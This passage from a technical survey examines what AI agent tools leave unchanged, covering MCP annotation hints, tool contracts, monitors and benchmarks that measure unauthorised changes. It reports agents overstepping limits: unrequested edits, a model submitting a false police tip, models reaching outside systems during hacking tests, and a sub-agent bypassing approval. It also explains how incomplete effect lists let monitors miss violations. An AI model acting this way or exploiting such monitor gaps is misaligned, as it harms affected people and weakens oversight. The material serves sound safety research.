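One response to all these difficulties is to claim less. Instead of claiming that the call changed nothing else, one can claim that nothing in specified tables changed between two snapshots, except for listed items and ignoring listed columns. This claim specifies which items to compare and what counts as the same. It is also about a call that has already happened, so neither the undecidability result nor the sampling bound applies. If a comparison takes 0.3 seconds, a company may be able to run it after every important call instead of relying on a sample.

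*Before the First Edit?* (2026) uses a claim of this kind to study when guidance reaches a coding agent. The experiment has to identify the first action that changes the source code, so its software lists the Python files and computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for each one immediately before and after every action. If the hashes match, the files almost certainly have the same contents. The check doesn't cover network requests, which the study doesn't need to track.

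Such a check is sound only if running it does not change the store. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose scoring function reset the database, replayed the reference solution and never restored the agent's version, so a program that scored the run separately afterwards read the reference solution's state. In one constructed test, an agent that made no changes and just said goodbye passed the database check.

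Matching snapshots also show only that there was no net change, so they would not reveal that a call had closed a ticket and reopened it. If colleagues are using the tracker at the same time, a difference between the snapshots may come from their work rather than the agent's.

The narrower claim is enough when the next decision depends only on the listed store. For example, the airline's agent only needs the reservation to be still unflown when it cancels, whatever earlier calls did to a hotel booking or a log. It can reread the record just before cancelling, which is enough if nothing can change the record in between.

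Checking the store is not enough when the possible harm lies outside it. A search tool run by another company may leave every row of the tracker unchanged, but if the agent puts a customer's name and medical complaint in the query, that company now has them.

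## What do tool descriptions and contracts now say about unchanged state?

Comparing snapshots shows what a call left unchanged, but only after the call. When choosing a tool, an agent has to rely on what the tool's builder declared. A tool's name and argument schema don't specify what stays unchanged, and its plain-language description may or may not. The Model Context Protocol adds a few optional hints that work as coarse frame conditions. Some researchers have gone further and written tool contracts with preconditions and effects.

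### The protocol's four hints

Since March 2025, servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol have been able to attach annotations to each tool. One annotation is a display title, and the other four are true-or-false hints about the tool's behaviour, which the protocol's blog explains. The default value of each hint implies no frame condition (a statement of what a call leaves unchanged), but the opposite value does.

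| Hint | Default | Opposite value | Frame condition at the opposite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | false | true | the call changes nothing in its environment |
| destructiveHint | true | false | the call only adds to existing data |
| idempotentHint | false | true | repeating the call with the same arguments changes nothing more |
| openWorldHint | true | false | any effects stay within a closed domain |

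A client, the application that connects a model to the server, should therefore assume that a tool without annotations may make destructive changes. Dafny can safely assume that a method without a modifies clause changes no existing objects because its verifier checks the code, but the protocol does not check hints against the tool's code.

The hints leave room for interpretation even at their opposite values. A search tool that writes a line to a log is read-only if the log does not count as part of the environment. A tool that creates tickets only adds data, but it also changes the counter on the front page. According to the blog, "external" could mean anything outside a company's network or anything beyond the local machine, depending on where the server runs. openWorldHint covers both where a tool's effects may fall and what its output may bring in, such as instructions hidden in a web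 page.

`close_ticket` is not read-only. It overwrites a status, so it does more than add, and it sends an email outside the company, so its domain is open. It may be safe to repeat, if closing a closed ticket sends no further emails. Apart from that last hint, the accurate annotations are the defaults. They imply nothing about T3, because a tool that closed every ticket in the tracker would have the same annotations.

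No choice of hint values could express "only ticket t changes", because t is an argument of the call and a hint has one value for the whole tool. A shell tool, for example, has the same annotations whether the agent uses it to list a folder or to delete one. A group working on the protocol is discussing whether servers could also annotate individual responses, and whether clients should evaluate some annotations at run time. That would allow different values for different calls, but a true-or-false value still could not identify a ticket.

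### When a client may rely on a hint

*When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Model Context Protocol specification's rule that clients "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". The protocol's Java reference page, *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, extends the warning to the display title. The rule is needed because a server can declare a tool read-only and then delete the user's files.

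When the protocol's developers discussed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked how a client could use a flag it could not trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The developers settled on calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. According to the blog, most clients assume that anyone who installs a server trusts it.

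A hint can be wrong even when the server's owner is trustworthy. The builder of `close_ticket` might set openWorldHint to false without knowing that customers add people from other companies as watchers.

In practice, the hints rarely affect whether software asks for approval before a call. Yao and colleagues traced the code of 41 popular open-source applications and programming kits that connect models to tools. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive did not change whether the software asked a person before an ordinary call.

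Yao and colleagues also found destructive tools that servers had declared read-only or non-destructive. They paired each destructive tool in a sample with each of the 41 programs. If every program asked for approval unless the annotations marked a tool as safe, such declarations would still let the call run without approval in 5.4% of the pairs. The declarations were not necessarily careless or dishonest, because the researchers count sending a message as destructive, whereas the protocol contrasts "destructive" with "additive", and a message only adds something.

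### What 98,291 tools declare

Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, took a census of the annotations. Their snapshot of the protocol's official registry, taken on 27 July 2026, listed 18,688 distinct servers. They excluded the 9,454 servers without a remote address because they would have had to install and run them. They asked the other 9,234 for their tool lists; 4,838 returned at least one tool, and nearly all the rest failed to connect. The lists contained 98,291 tools, with a median of 11 per server. For each tool, Trofimov and Novikov recorded whether each hint was true, false or missing.

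One publisher published 45% of the tools and set all four hints on each, so excluding its tools changes the results considerably.

| | All 98,291 tools | The 54,064 tools from other publishers |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint set | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints set | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hint set | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Declared read-only, with destructiveHint also set | 52.8% | 26.0% |
| Not declared read-only, with destructiveHint set | 12.9% | 11.7% |
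| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Trofimov and Novikov give a separate figure for only one hint, destructiveHint, which servers set on 65.8% of tools. Each of the other three must be set on between 61.7% of tools, the share with all four hints, and 74.0%, the share with at least one.

destructiveHint has no meaning for a read-only tool, and most of the tools that set it are read-only. Only 12.9% of tools use it where it applies. Subtracting the 3.1% that declare themselves destructive leaves about 10% that declare that they make changes but only add. Together with the read-only tools in the table, at least 62% of all tools therefore come with a declaration that existing data will stay as it was. Among the other publishers' tools, the share is about a third.

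A declaration does not show that its author thought about the tool. The most common combination of declarations, found on 39.9% of all tools, is read-only, non-destructive, safe to repeat and open-world. The largest publisher used this combination as a template, and excluding that publisher lowers the share to 7.3%.

The researchers called none of the tools, so the census measures how often servers declare a frame condition, not how often the declarations are true. Its results may not apply to servers that did not respond or that users install on their own machines.

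Trofimov and Novikov also considered what a system would need to know to recover safely when a series of calls goes wrong, such as whether it can undo an effect or run two calls in either order. They concluded that the four hints cannot fully express any of the eight capabilities they identified. Whether two calls can run in either order is also a frame question, because the order doesn't matter if neither call changes anything the other uses. But that depends on both tools and their arguments, so a hint attached to one tool cannot express it.

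### Contracts for benchmark tools

To find out whether a tool matches its description, someone has to run it. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, did this for the simulated tools in benchmarks for agents. Their main audit, published in September 2026, covered 34 tools that are supposed to change something:

- 19 from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company
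- 7 from AgentDojo, a test of agents' security
- 5 from MM-ToolSandbox, which uses images as well as text
- 3 from MedAgentBench, which simulates electronic health records

For each tool outside MedAgentBench, a person or a language model read the text that describes the tool and wrote a contract. A contract has separate clauses for preconditions, effects and frame conditions, among other things. Each clause cites the text it comes from, if any. A program then created a fresh copy of the benchmark's environment, took snapshots before and after calling the tool, and evaluated the clauses. The researchers confirmed any reported defect by reading the source code. They checked MedAgentBench's tools entirely by hand.

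Their worked example is `refuel_data`, a tau2-bench tool that adds mobile data to a phone line. According to its description, the line must be active. The contract makes this a precondition and requires the call to return an error and change nothing if the line is inactive. When the program tried to add 40 gigabytes to a suspended line, the tool added the data, created a draft bill for $80 and reported success. In the source code, someone had commented out the check that should have stopped it.

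The contract for `refuel_data` also has two frame clauses, but the researchers had to supply their meaning because no text about the tool supported them. A violation of either clause would therefore not count toward the headline findings, which include only defects in clauses that come from text an agent can see. For example, if `refuel_data` had also changed another customer's balance, that would not have contradicted its description.

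Some natural frame conditions cannot be written in the contract language. `cancel_reservation` should leave all other reservations unchanged, but the language has no way to exclude one record from a collection. A clause requiring the whole collection to stay unchanged would fail on every successful cancellation, because the collection includes the cancelled reservation. The published contract therefore has a weaker clause, which requires an unrelated collection to stay unchanged. For the ticket tracker, a similar clause would require the list of staff to stay unchanged when T1 is closed, but would not cover T3.

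The program evaluates frame clauses only on calls that meet all the preconditions and succeed, on the stated grounds that a call ending in an error leaves the state unchanged. This is true of a tool that checks everything before it writes, but not of one that changes a record and then fails. Calls that break a precondition get a separate check for changes, as in the case of the suspended line, but calls that meet the preconditions and then fail get no frame check.

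One successful call is also a small sample and may not include a ticket with duplicates. An earlier version of the program skipped 35 frame clauses without warning, but Bellibatlu and colleagues found and fixed the problem before producing their results.

Many clauses of all kinds received no verdict because no test call reached the state they describe. This happened to 96 of the 180 clauses on tau2-bench, 11 of 60 in the main audit of AgentDojo and 4 of 27 on MM-ToolSandbox. A tool still counts as conforming if some of its clauses pass and the rest have no verdict.

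### A tool that does only too much

Bellibatlu and colleagues sort defects into six classes. None clearly covers a faulty `close_ticket(T1)` that closes T1 as promised but also deletes T3.

| Class | What the rule detects | Does it cover the deletion of T3? |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom Effect | the tool reports success but the promised change is missing | no, because T1 is closed |
| Unenforced Precondition | a call that should fail gives no error or changes something | no, because the call was allowed |
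| Ignored Argument | changing an argument that should matter makes no difference | no, because the tool closes whichever ticket the agent names |
| Partial Effect | some promised effects happen and others do not | no, because the only promised effect happened |
| Invariant Break | a permitted series of calls breaks a general rule of the environment | only if someone has written a rule that the deletion breaks |
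| Reset Leak | resetting the environment does not restore its first state | no, if the reset brings T3 back |

If the contract had a frame clause about T3, the clause would fail. But the classification puts a failed frame clause under Partial Effect only when an effect clause fails on the same call. It has no separate class for a tool that does everything its contract requires and also does something else.

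This gap arises because the audit defines a defect as a difference between the behavior the interface describes to the agent and what the code does, so a simplification disclosed in the interface is harmless. The definition works well for missing effects, because descriptions usually state what a tool is meant to do, but less well for extra effects, because a description with no frame condition does not rule them out.

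The main audit confirmed seven defects in tools. One is the missing check in `refuel_data`, and in the other six the tool does less than it is supposed to. For example, `cancel_reservation` never releases the seats, and MedAgentBench reports successful changes to health records when no code makes them. In a complete audit of the 25 AgentDojo tools that change something, at least five failed to do something stated in their descriptions. These findings do not show that tools rarely do too much, since the audit's method was poorly suited to detecting that.

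Tests with planted faults confirm that a clean result is weak evidence. The researchers inserted faults from the six classes into real benchmark tools. Of the 44 faults with a clear outcome, the program detected 11 and missed 33. In 29 of the misses, a clause covered the fault but no test call revealed it. In a second test, they altered code in a small invented environment without regard to the six classes. Of the 229 alterations that changed the tools' behaviour, the program missed 225, 119 of them because no clause covered the change. Neither test gives a separate figure for unlisted changes.

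The benchmarks' own scoring may not reveal such changes either. For airline tasks, tau2-bench compares the final database from the agent's run with the one from a reference run that uses the same tools. If `cancel_reservation` altered an unrelated record in the same way every time, both databases would contain the alteration and the comparison would succeed.

### ToolGate

The audit uses contracts to test whether a tool matches its description. Other researchers rely on contracts to track the state of the world while the agent is working. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) stores a set of trusted facts, each with a key, a value and a type, and gives every tool a contract in the form of a Hoare triple. Before a call, the software checks the precondition against the stored facts. After the call, it checks the postcondition, which is a condition on the stored facts and the tool's result.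 If the postcondition holds, the software updates the facts. Otherwise, it discards the result and tries another tool.

The contract for a tool that lists files shows what happens to everything else. If S is the set of facts before the call and r is the list of files that the tool returns, the new set is:

S′ = S ∪ {(last_ls, r, ListType)}

The update adds one fact and keeps all the others, as STRIPS does. If the agent closes T1 and the software updates only T1's entry, T2's entry remains "open", and a tool that requires T2 to be open will pass its precondition check.

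Liu and colleagues sketch a proof that every run of the system is safe if its contracts are sound. A contract is sound if accepted results always lead to a set of facts that is well typed and consistent. "T2 is open" is well typed and does not contradict "T1 is closed", so the contract for `close_ticket` can be sound even when the stored facts don't match the tracker.

The file-listing tool's postcondition can make a wrong entry in the stored facts last longer. It requires the returned list to match the files in those facts. If an earlier call created a file without declaring it, the returned list will include the new file but the stored facts will not, so the software will discard the correct list and keep the outdated facts.

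The rule for rejected results causes a similar problem. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a weather service returns a temperature and a description but not the humidity that the postcondition requires, so the software leaves the stored facts unchanged and calls another service. This is harmless for a weather lookup. But if `close_ticket` returned its result in the wrong format after T1 and T2 had closed and the emails had gone out, the software would record no change and look for another tool to do the job again.

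Liu and colleagues tested ToolGate on ToolBench, a collection of more than 16,000 public interfaces, and on MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real servers. The table gives average success rates on three groups of MCP-Universe tasks.

| System | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ToolGate | 57.0% | 38.0% |
| ToolGate without precondition checks | 52.5% | 34.5% |
| ToolGate without postcondition checks | 46.2% | 30.9% |
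| ToolGate without either | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| ToolChain*, the best competing method | 51.5% | 34.2% |

The checks clearly helped, and the checks on results helped most. The lead over the best competing method is less certain because the task groups are small. With GPT-5.2, the lead is two tasks out of 33 in managing code repositories and two out of 40 in financial analysis.

On MCP-Universe, the software rejected 17.6% of calls before they ran, for reasons such as invented identifiers. It rejected another 11.8% after they ran, because of their results. More than half of these results were empty, and many of those probably came from searches that changed nothing. If any of the other calls rejected after running did change something, the software did not record the change in the stored facts. Liu and colleagues measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether the stored facts matched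 the world.

### Contract2Tool

Writing contracts for hundreds of tools by hand is slow, and the contracts go out of date. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses language models to write them from each tool's name, description, schema, documentation and traces of past calls. A contract lists the variables a tool requires, the variables it produces, a risk level and, optionally, a cost. In a calendar, for example, `search_events` produces an event identifier, which `update_event` requires. The contract has no field for what a tool deletes or leaves unchanged.

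The contracts are meant for a filter that Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, had introduced. At each step, the filter looks for the shortest series of tools that leads from the current state to the goal, and shows the model only the first tool in that series. The state is a set of known variables. If E is the set of variables that a tool produces, the state after a call is:

s′ = s ∪ E

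Each new state includes the old one, so variables are never removed. This amounts to STRIPS without the delete lists. If an agent finds an event and deletes it, the event's identifier stays in the state, so the filter may still offer `update_event` for the deleted event. If an agent closes a ticket and then reopens it, the state contains both "ticket closed" and "ticket reopened". The filter treats a goal as reached once all its variables are in the state, so a goal of closing the ticket would still count as reached.

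Both systems assume that unmentioned facts persist, but they keep different information.

| | ToolGate | Contract2Tool with its filter |
|---|---|---|
| What the state contains | facts with values, such as "T2 is open" | the names of known variables, such as "event identifier" |
| Facts the contract does not mention | keep their old values | stay in the state |
| Can a call remove or replace a fact? | yes, if someone writes the update that way, though the published examples only add facts | no |
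| Can the contract promise that only ticket t changes? | only about the stored facts, not the tracker | no |

A successor state axiom also assumes that a fact persists, but whoever writes the axiom must first list everything that could change that fact. Neither system has this step, so nobody has to ask what else might close T2.

Babu and Iyer tested the learned contracts on 100 invented tools and 102 tasks involving calendars, email and files. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the best contracts when it had both documentation and traces. They listed the required variables perfectly and scored 0.98 out of 1 on the produced ones. From documentation alone, several models inferred that a calendar search produces a list of events but missed the identifier that the next tool needs. The filter offered the right tool in 84.1% of 283 steps when Opus 4.8 wrote the contracts from documentation alone, and in every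 step when it also had traces.

Averaged over four models, agents completed 98.0% of the tasks with the learned contracts and 99.0% with the correct ones. Without the filter, when all 100 tools were visible, they completed 77.5%. The filter also cut the text the models processed per task by about 90%, from 26,172 tokens to 2,528.

These figures show that a model can learn which tools must be called before others. They provide no evidence about unchanged state, because the researchers simulated every call with a fixed output. In the simulation, as in the contracts, a successful call only adds variables, so no task could fail because an earlier call had deleted a record or changed one its contract did not mention.

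## How does an incomplete frame let side effects go unrecorded, and how often does it happen?

Software that monitors an agent usually relies on the specifications of the agent's tools. Developers building an audit log, a rule monitor or an automatic test have to choose which parts of the state to store, update or compare, and they naturally start with the effects listed in each specification. An effect that the specification omits is therefore likely to be missing from the log, the monitor and the test.

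Several benchmarks from 2026 measure how often unrequested changes happen, but they mainly cover agents that make unnecessary calls rather than tools that do more than their specifications list.

### Recording, tracking and comparing

Suppose a company keeps an audit log that stores, for each call, the old and new values of the fields named in the tool's specification. For `close_ticket(T1)`, the log records only that T1's status changed from open to closed. It omits the closing of T2, the new counter value and the emails. Because the software didn't read T2's status before the call, an investigator who finds T2 closed a week later can't tell from the log whether it was open beforehand. An undo function built on the log would reopen T1 and leave T2 closed.

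A monitor that checks rules during a run often keeps its own copy of the state, since rereading the whole tracker after every call would be slow. ToolGate's stored facts are an example. If ŝ is the copy and E(c) is the set of changes that the specification of call c lists, the monitor updates each item x like this:

ŝ′(x) = the new value that E(c) gives for x, if there is one

ŝ′(x) = ŝ(x), otherwise

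The copy keeps the old value of anything the specification doesn't mention, so it gradually diverges from the tracker. Suppose the agent closes T1 and then reopens it, and each tool's specification lists only the change to T1's status. As in Zendesk, reopening a ticket does not reopen the tickets linked to it.

| | Monitor's copy | Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | T1 open, T2 open, counter 3 | T1 open, T2 open, counter 3 |
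| After `close_ticket(T1)` | T1 closed, T2 open, counter 3 | T1 closed, T2 closed, counter 1 |
| After `reopen_ticket(T1)` | T1 open, T2 open, counter 3 | T1 open, T2 closed, counter 2 |

After the two calls, the monitor's copy is the same as at the start, as if the agent had undone everything. The entry for T2 stays wrong until a call lists a change to T2 or someone rereads the ticket. In the meantime, if the agent relies on the copy to send progress reports on open tickets, it will tell T2's customer that work is continuing. If the monitor rereads T2 just after the agent adds a comment to it, the discrepancy will appear then, and a developer may look for the fault in the comment tool.

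An automatic test usually runs after the agent has finished. If it only checks whether T1's status is "closed", it will miss that T2 was closed, even with complete snapshots from before and after the run. The benchmark Khurdi examined missed unauthorised changes in this way. This kind of gap is easier to repair than a gap in a log, because anyone who kept the snapshots can go back and compare more fields.

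### One trace and two verdicts

Take the rule that no message leaves the company without approval. As a formula over the steps of a trace, it is:

∀i ∀m (Sends(i, m) ∧ External(m) → ∃j (j < i ∧ Approves(j, m)))

If the call at step i sends a message m to someone outside the company, an earlier step j must have approved m.

The trace has two steps. The agent reads T1 and gets back its title, status and two watchers: Ana, who works at the company, and Lena, who works for a customer. Then it calls `close_ticket(T1)` and gets back "T1 closed". A trace contains only calls and results, so the monitor needs a list of each tool's effects to work out when Sends is true.

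| Step | Call | Effects in the incomplete list | Effects after someone adds the emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_ticket(T1)` | none | none |
| 2 | `close_ticket(T1)` | T1 closes | T1 closes, and a notice goes to Ana and to Lena |
| | Verdict on the rule | satisfied | violated at step 2 |

With the incomplete list, Sends is false at both steps for every message. A statement about all external messages is true when there are none, so the monitor reports that the agent kept the rule, even though Lena has the email. Once someone adds the notices to the specification, the monitor can derive Sends(2, notice to Lena) from the same trace. That notice is external and no earlier step approved it, so the formula is false and the monitor reports a violation.

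Adding the effect to the list would not have been enough if the result of step 1 had left out the watchers. The monitor should then return "unknown", but one that treats a missing list of watchers as an empty one would again report that the agent kept the rule. The monitor could also return "unknown" for any call whose specification has no frame condition about messages. This would be more accurate than "satisfied", but so few specifications contain such conditions that the monitor would almost always return "unknown".

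A monitor that checks the rule after step 2 finds the violation only once the email has gone out. One that looks up the effects before passing the call to the tracker can hold it until a person approves the notice to Lena. Both monitors use the same list of effects, so an omission that keeps the first from detecting a violation also keeps the second from stopping it.

An omission can also cause a false alarm. Suppose another rule requires that watchers be notified of every ticket the agent closes. The incomplete list omits the tracker's notices, so the monitor reports a violation even though the tracker sent them. If the agent responds by emailing the watchers itself, Lena gets two emails.

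*ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a programming language for agent systems that lets developers write rules of this kind for a compiler to check. In the paper's example, a request for approval must come before the first request to change a code repository. This rule is looser than the formula above, because one request for approval is enough for all later changes, and a separate line of the program has to check whether the person agreed.

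The language prevents one way of losing an effect. If a dry run intercepts a write, so that no file changes, the compiler still counts the request when it checks the rule. But these requests are operations in the agent's own program, while the tracker's server sends its notices itself after receiving the request to close T1. The compiler would count those notices only if the tool's author had represented them as an operation.

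### Extra effects and extra calls

In the trace above, T2 closed although the agent made no call about it. Suppose the agent had also called `close_ticket(T3)`, although the user had asked it to close only T1. That call did what its specification lists, so the tool's frame is not at fault. The agent went beyond the request, and a reader can see this in the trace. Papers on agents often call such a change a side effect, but it is not one if the term means an effect that the call's specification omits.

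Comparing three versions of the final state can separate the two causes. The authorised state contains only the changes the user asked for. The predicted state is the starting state with the listed effects of every call in the trace applied to it. The actual state is what the tracker contains afterwards.

| Version of the final state | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised | closed | open | open |
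| Predicted from the trace | closed | open | closed |
| Actual | closed | closed | closed |

The authorised and predicted states differ on T3 because of the calls the agent chose. The predicted and actual states differ on T2 because the specification does not match the tool. A test that compares only the authorised and actual states detects both changes but doesn't show whether the agent or the tool was responsible for each.

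### Agent-Diff

*Agent-Diff* compares the state a task authorises with the state the agent actually leaves. Its 224 tasks involve Box (file storage), Slack (messaging), Linear (project management) and Google Calendar. The agent writes code that sends requests to replicas of these services, and the benchmark's software compares the replicas' tables before and after the run.

Each task has a list of assertions about what should change. For closing T1, an assertion might require that T1 is the only ticket that changed and that its new status is closed. Every insertion, deletion and update must match an assertion or affect only fields that the task excludes, such as the time of the last update. Any other change fails the task and reduces its partial score to zero, even if the agent did everything the user asked.

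Without documentation for the services, the nine models passed between 29% of the tasks (Llama 4 Scout) and 76% (DeepSeek V3.2). Documentation for the relevant service raised the average pass rate by seven points. But a task can fail because a requested change is missing or because an unrequested one is present, and the pass rate does not distinguish between the two. It shows only that DeepSeek V3.2 made unrequested changes in at most 24% of its runs. The true rate may be far lower, because the agents made many ordinary mistakes. The researchers found errors in request parameters in 43% of the runs they analysed.

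The replicas leave out notifications, analytics and caching, on the grounds that the agent can't see them and they don't matter for the evaluation. A replica of the ticket tracker built this way would not include the email to Lena.

What happened to T2 would depend on whether the replica included the tracker's rule that closes duplicates. If it did, and the task's author had not allowed for the rule, an agent that made only the requested call would fail. If it did not, the agent would pass, but the result would not apply to the real tracker. The researchers built the replicas from public documentation and tested them against the real services, but public documentation does not include the automations that an individual company has set up.

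### SABench

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 tasks with email, calendars and tickets. For each task, the researchers specified the set A of changes that the user has authorised. The software extracts from the trace the set W of successful calls that change something, and computes the unauthorised changes:

W ∖ A

A includes a small allowance for routine bookkeeping, so an agent that replies to an email may also mark it as read.

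In one task, the agent is asked to respond to a client's emailed complaint about a technical fault, which also has an open ticket in the ticket system. The agent is authorised to reply to the email but not to comment on the ticket. Four of the 11 models did both, and a test that checked only for the reply would have passed them.

The researchers ran each model once on every task, for 2,211 runs in total. In 15.2% of them, the model made at least one unauthorised change, and about half of those runs included a change that people outside the company could see. The rate of runs with unauthorised changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Among the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change.

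This last figure overstates how often a model finishes its task and does something extra. In 45 of the tasks, the request is ambiguous, for example because two emails fit the description, and the agent should ask before it changes anything. These tasks have no goal conditions, so all 495 runs count as having reached the goal, including the 192 in which the model went ahead without asking. In the other 156 tasks, 60 of the 1,477 runs that reached the goal included an unauthorised change. This rate, 4.1%, is the better estimate of how often a test that checks only the goal would pass a run that changed something else.

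Links between records made unauthorised changes more common. The rate was 22.1% when the target belonged to a structure such as a series of meetings or a parent ticket with child tickets, and 21.0% when related records were in different tools, compared with 9.4% when the target was largely unconnected to other records.

Whether a change is authorised is partly a matter of judgement. Three people judged 106 possible changes without seeing the software's verdicts, and reached no clear majority on 28 of them. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the software 72 times.

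The researchers also told three of the models to stop and ask before making any external change or changing anything the user had not named. On 115 of the harder tasks, this reduced the rate of unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. With GPT-5.4, external unauthorised changes fell from 12.2% of runs to none. An instruction like this can only help if the agent recognises that a call will have an external effect. The one-line specification of `close_ticket` doesn't mention email, so an agent would have no reason to ask.

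SABench replays the changes from the trace on a copy of the starting state instead of inspecting a live database, so anything a tool did beyond its specification would not affect the result. In one type of task, the agent must move a meeting with outside guests, and SABench counts sending them new invitations as unauthorised. If the calendar sent the invitations automatically, the trace would contain only the authorised move and the agent would pass.

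### VeriHarm-Bench

*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that write and run shell commands. Each of its 150 tasks has one test for the requested result and another for a particular harm. In one task, the agent must write a script that appends file2.txt to file1.txt and renumbers the lines. Running the script again must not append the same content twice. An agent met this requirement by emptying file2.txt after the merge. It passed the first test because file1.txt was correct, but the harm test detected that file2.txt was empty.

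The harm test in this task checks only one frame condition, that the script leaves the contents of file2.txt unchanged. Adding one such test to each task greatly reduced the share of runs counted as successful.

| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it and did the harm | Completed it without the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
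| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

These rates do not measure how often agents do harm in ordinary use, because Chen and colleagues selected the tasks for harm. They started with 200 ordinary shell tasks and had a language model slightly change the wording, up to five times, until a weaker agent completed the task but also caused harm. This produced 1,046 candidates. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which rewrote the tasks, also rated the candidates, and the researchers kept the 150 with the highest average scores. Three people reviewed a sample of 25 from the 150 and accepted 21 as valid, so some of the recorded harms may not be real.

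When GPT-5.5 rewrote the tasks, 70.6% of its searches found a harmful version within five attempts. The rewritten requests were meant to be realistic and to avoid asking for the harm. Problems found with weaker agents also carried over to the four stronger ones in the table.

The rates are too low in one respect, because each test looks for a single harm. An agent that left file2.txt alone but deleted a third file would count as safe unless the test covered that file. The tests also examine only the final state of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent works. Chen and colleagues point out that this misses temporary changes, such as a permission that an agent widens and later restores. The tests would also miss a message sent to someone outside unless it left a record in the sandbox.

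### What the rates leave out

The table applies each benchmark's method to the ticket tracker, in a run where the agent closes T3 as well as T1.

| Benchmark | What it compares | Would it find that the agent closed T3? | Would it find that closing T1 also closed T2? | Would it find the email to Lena? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Diff | a replica's tables before and after the run | yes | only if the replica includes the duplicate rule | no |
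| SABench | calls in the trace with an authorised set | yes | no | no |
| VeriHarm-Bench | the final state with one particular harm | only if the test is about T3 | only if the test is about T2 | no, unless the test is about a stored copy of the email |

None of the three gives a rate for tools that do more than their specifications list. SABench excludes such changes by design. Agent-Diff could detect some of them but does not count them separately. The shell in VeriHarm-Bench runs whatever the agent writes, so emptying file2.txt was the agent's choice. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared tools with their descriptions, but their audit was poorly suited to finding extra effects. It is therefore still unknown how often agents' tools have side effects in this sense.

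### Documented cases

A side effect can fall outside the store that people are watching. Tan and colleagues recount a report from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a sub-agent was assigned to review a proposed code change without modifying anything. It called an image-generation tool, which saved an unrelated image outside the repository. The repository's files did not change, so comparing them would have revealed nothing. The sub-agent chose to call the tool, but the tool's frame was also at fault if its description did not mention the saved file. Tan and colleagues do not say whether it did.

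They also cite a report about aider, another coding assistant. A user who wanted a patch to review turned on an option to show the differences between versions, but aider also modified the files. This is closer to a faulty frame, because the option's name suggests that it only displays something. With the dry-run option added, the user got no patch. In a third report, about the coding agent Goose, the main session required approval for sensitive tools, but a sub-agent started in automatic mode and ran them without sending the main session's client a request for approval.

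A case in Philadelphia took much longer to come to light. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later.

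The police did not know about the tip because it had never reached them. When they looked, they found it in the website's records, labeled as spam. This explains their part of the delay. Fortune does not report when Anthropic discovered the tip or why nobody there noticed it earlier.

The form worked as such forms normally do, so the problem was an extra call rather than a faulty tool frame. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company told the police, lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action. It describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal.

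A false frame condition played a larger part in four incidents during tests of Claude models' hacking abilities. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, which implies that their actions would change nothing outside it. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains why the company's first search found only three of the four incidents. The search covered about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached the internet. The company used an AI agent because there were so many transcripts, and the search missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation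 that evaluates AI models, and found the fourth incident among them.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, and the company found no further cases of similar or greater severity. Because the search covered transcripts and not the outside systems, it could not find effects that left no sign in a transcript.

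## Can a tool be built so that its frame is known to hold?

Snapshots and trace searches look for unlisted changes after a call has made them. A developer can instead try to build the tool, or the system around it, so that such changes are either impossible or detected before the call runs. In 2026, researchers proposed four ways of doing this: analysing the tool's code, restricting where an update may write, restricting what the agent's own code can reach, and requiring machine-checked proofs. Each gives a guarantee about a different part of the system, but none covers a service whose code the developer cannot inspect.

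### Analysing the tool's code

Static analysis examines a program without running it and considers every way the program could run. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026) use it in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* to find out how a tool can affect the outside world. They first mark the functions in a programming language's standard library that write files or use the network. Their software then follows the tool's code from its starting point and collects every marked function that the code can reach. They call the resulting short list of effects a synopsis.

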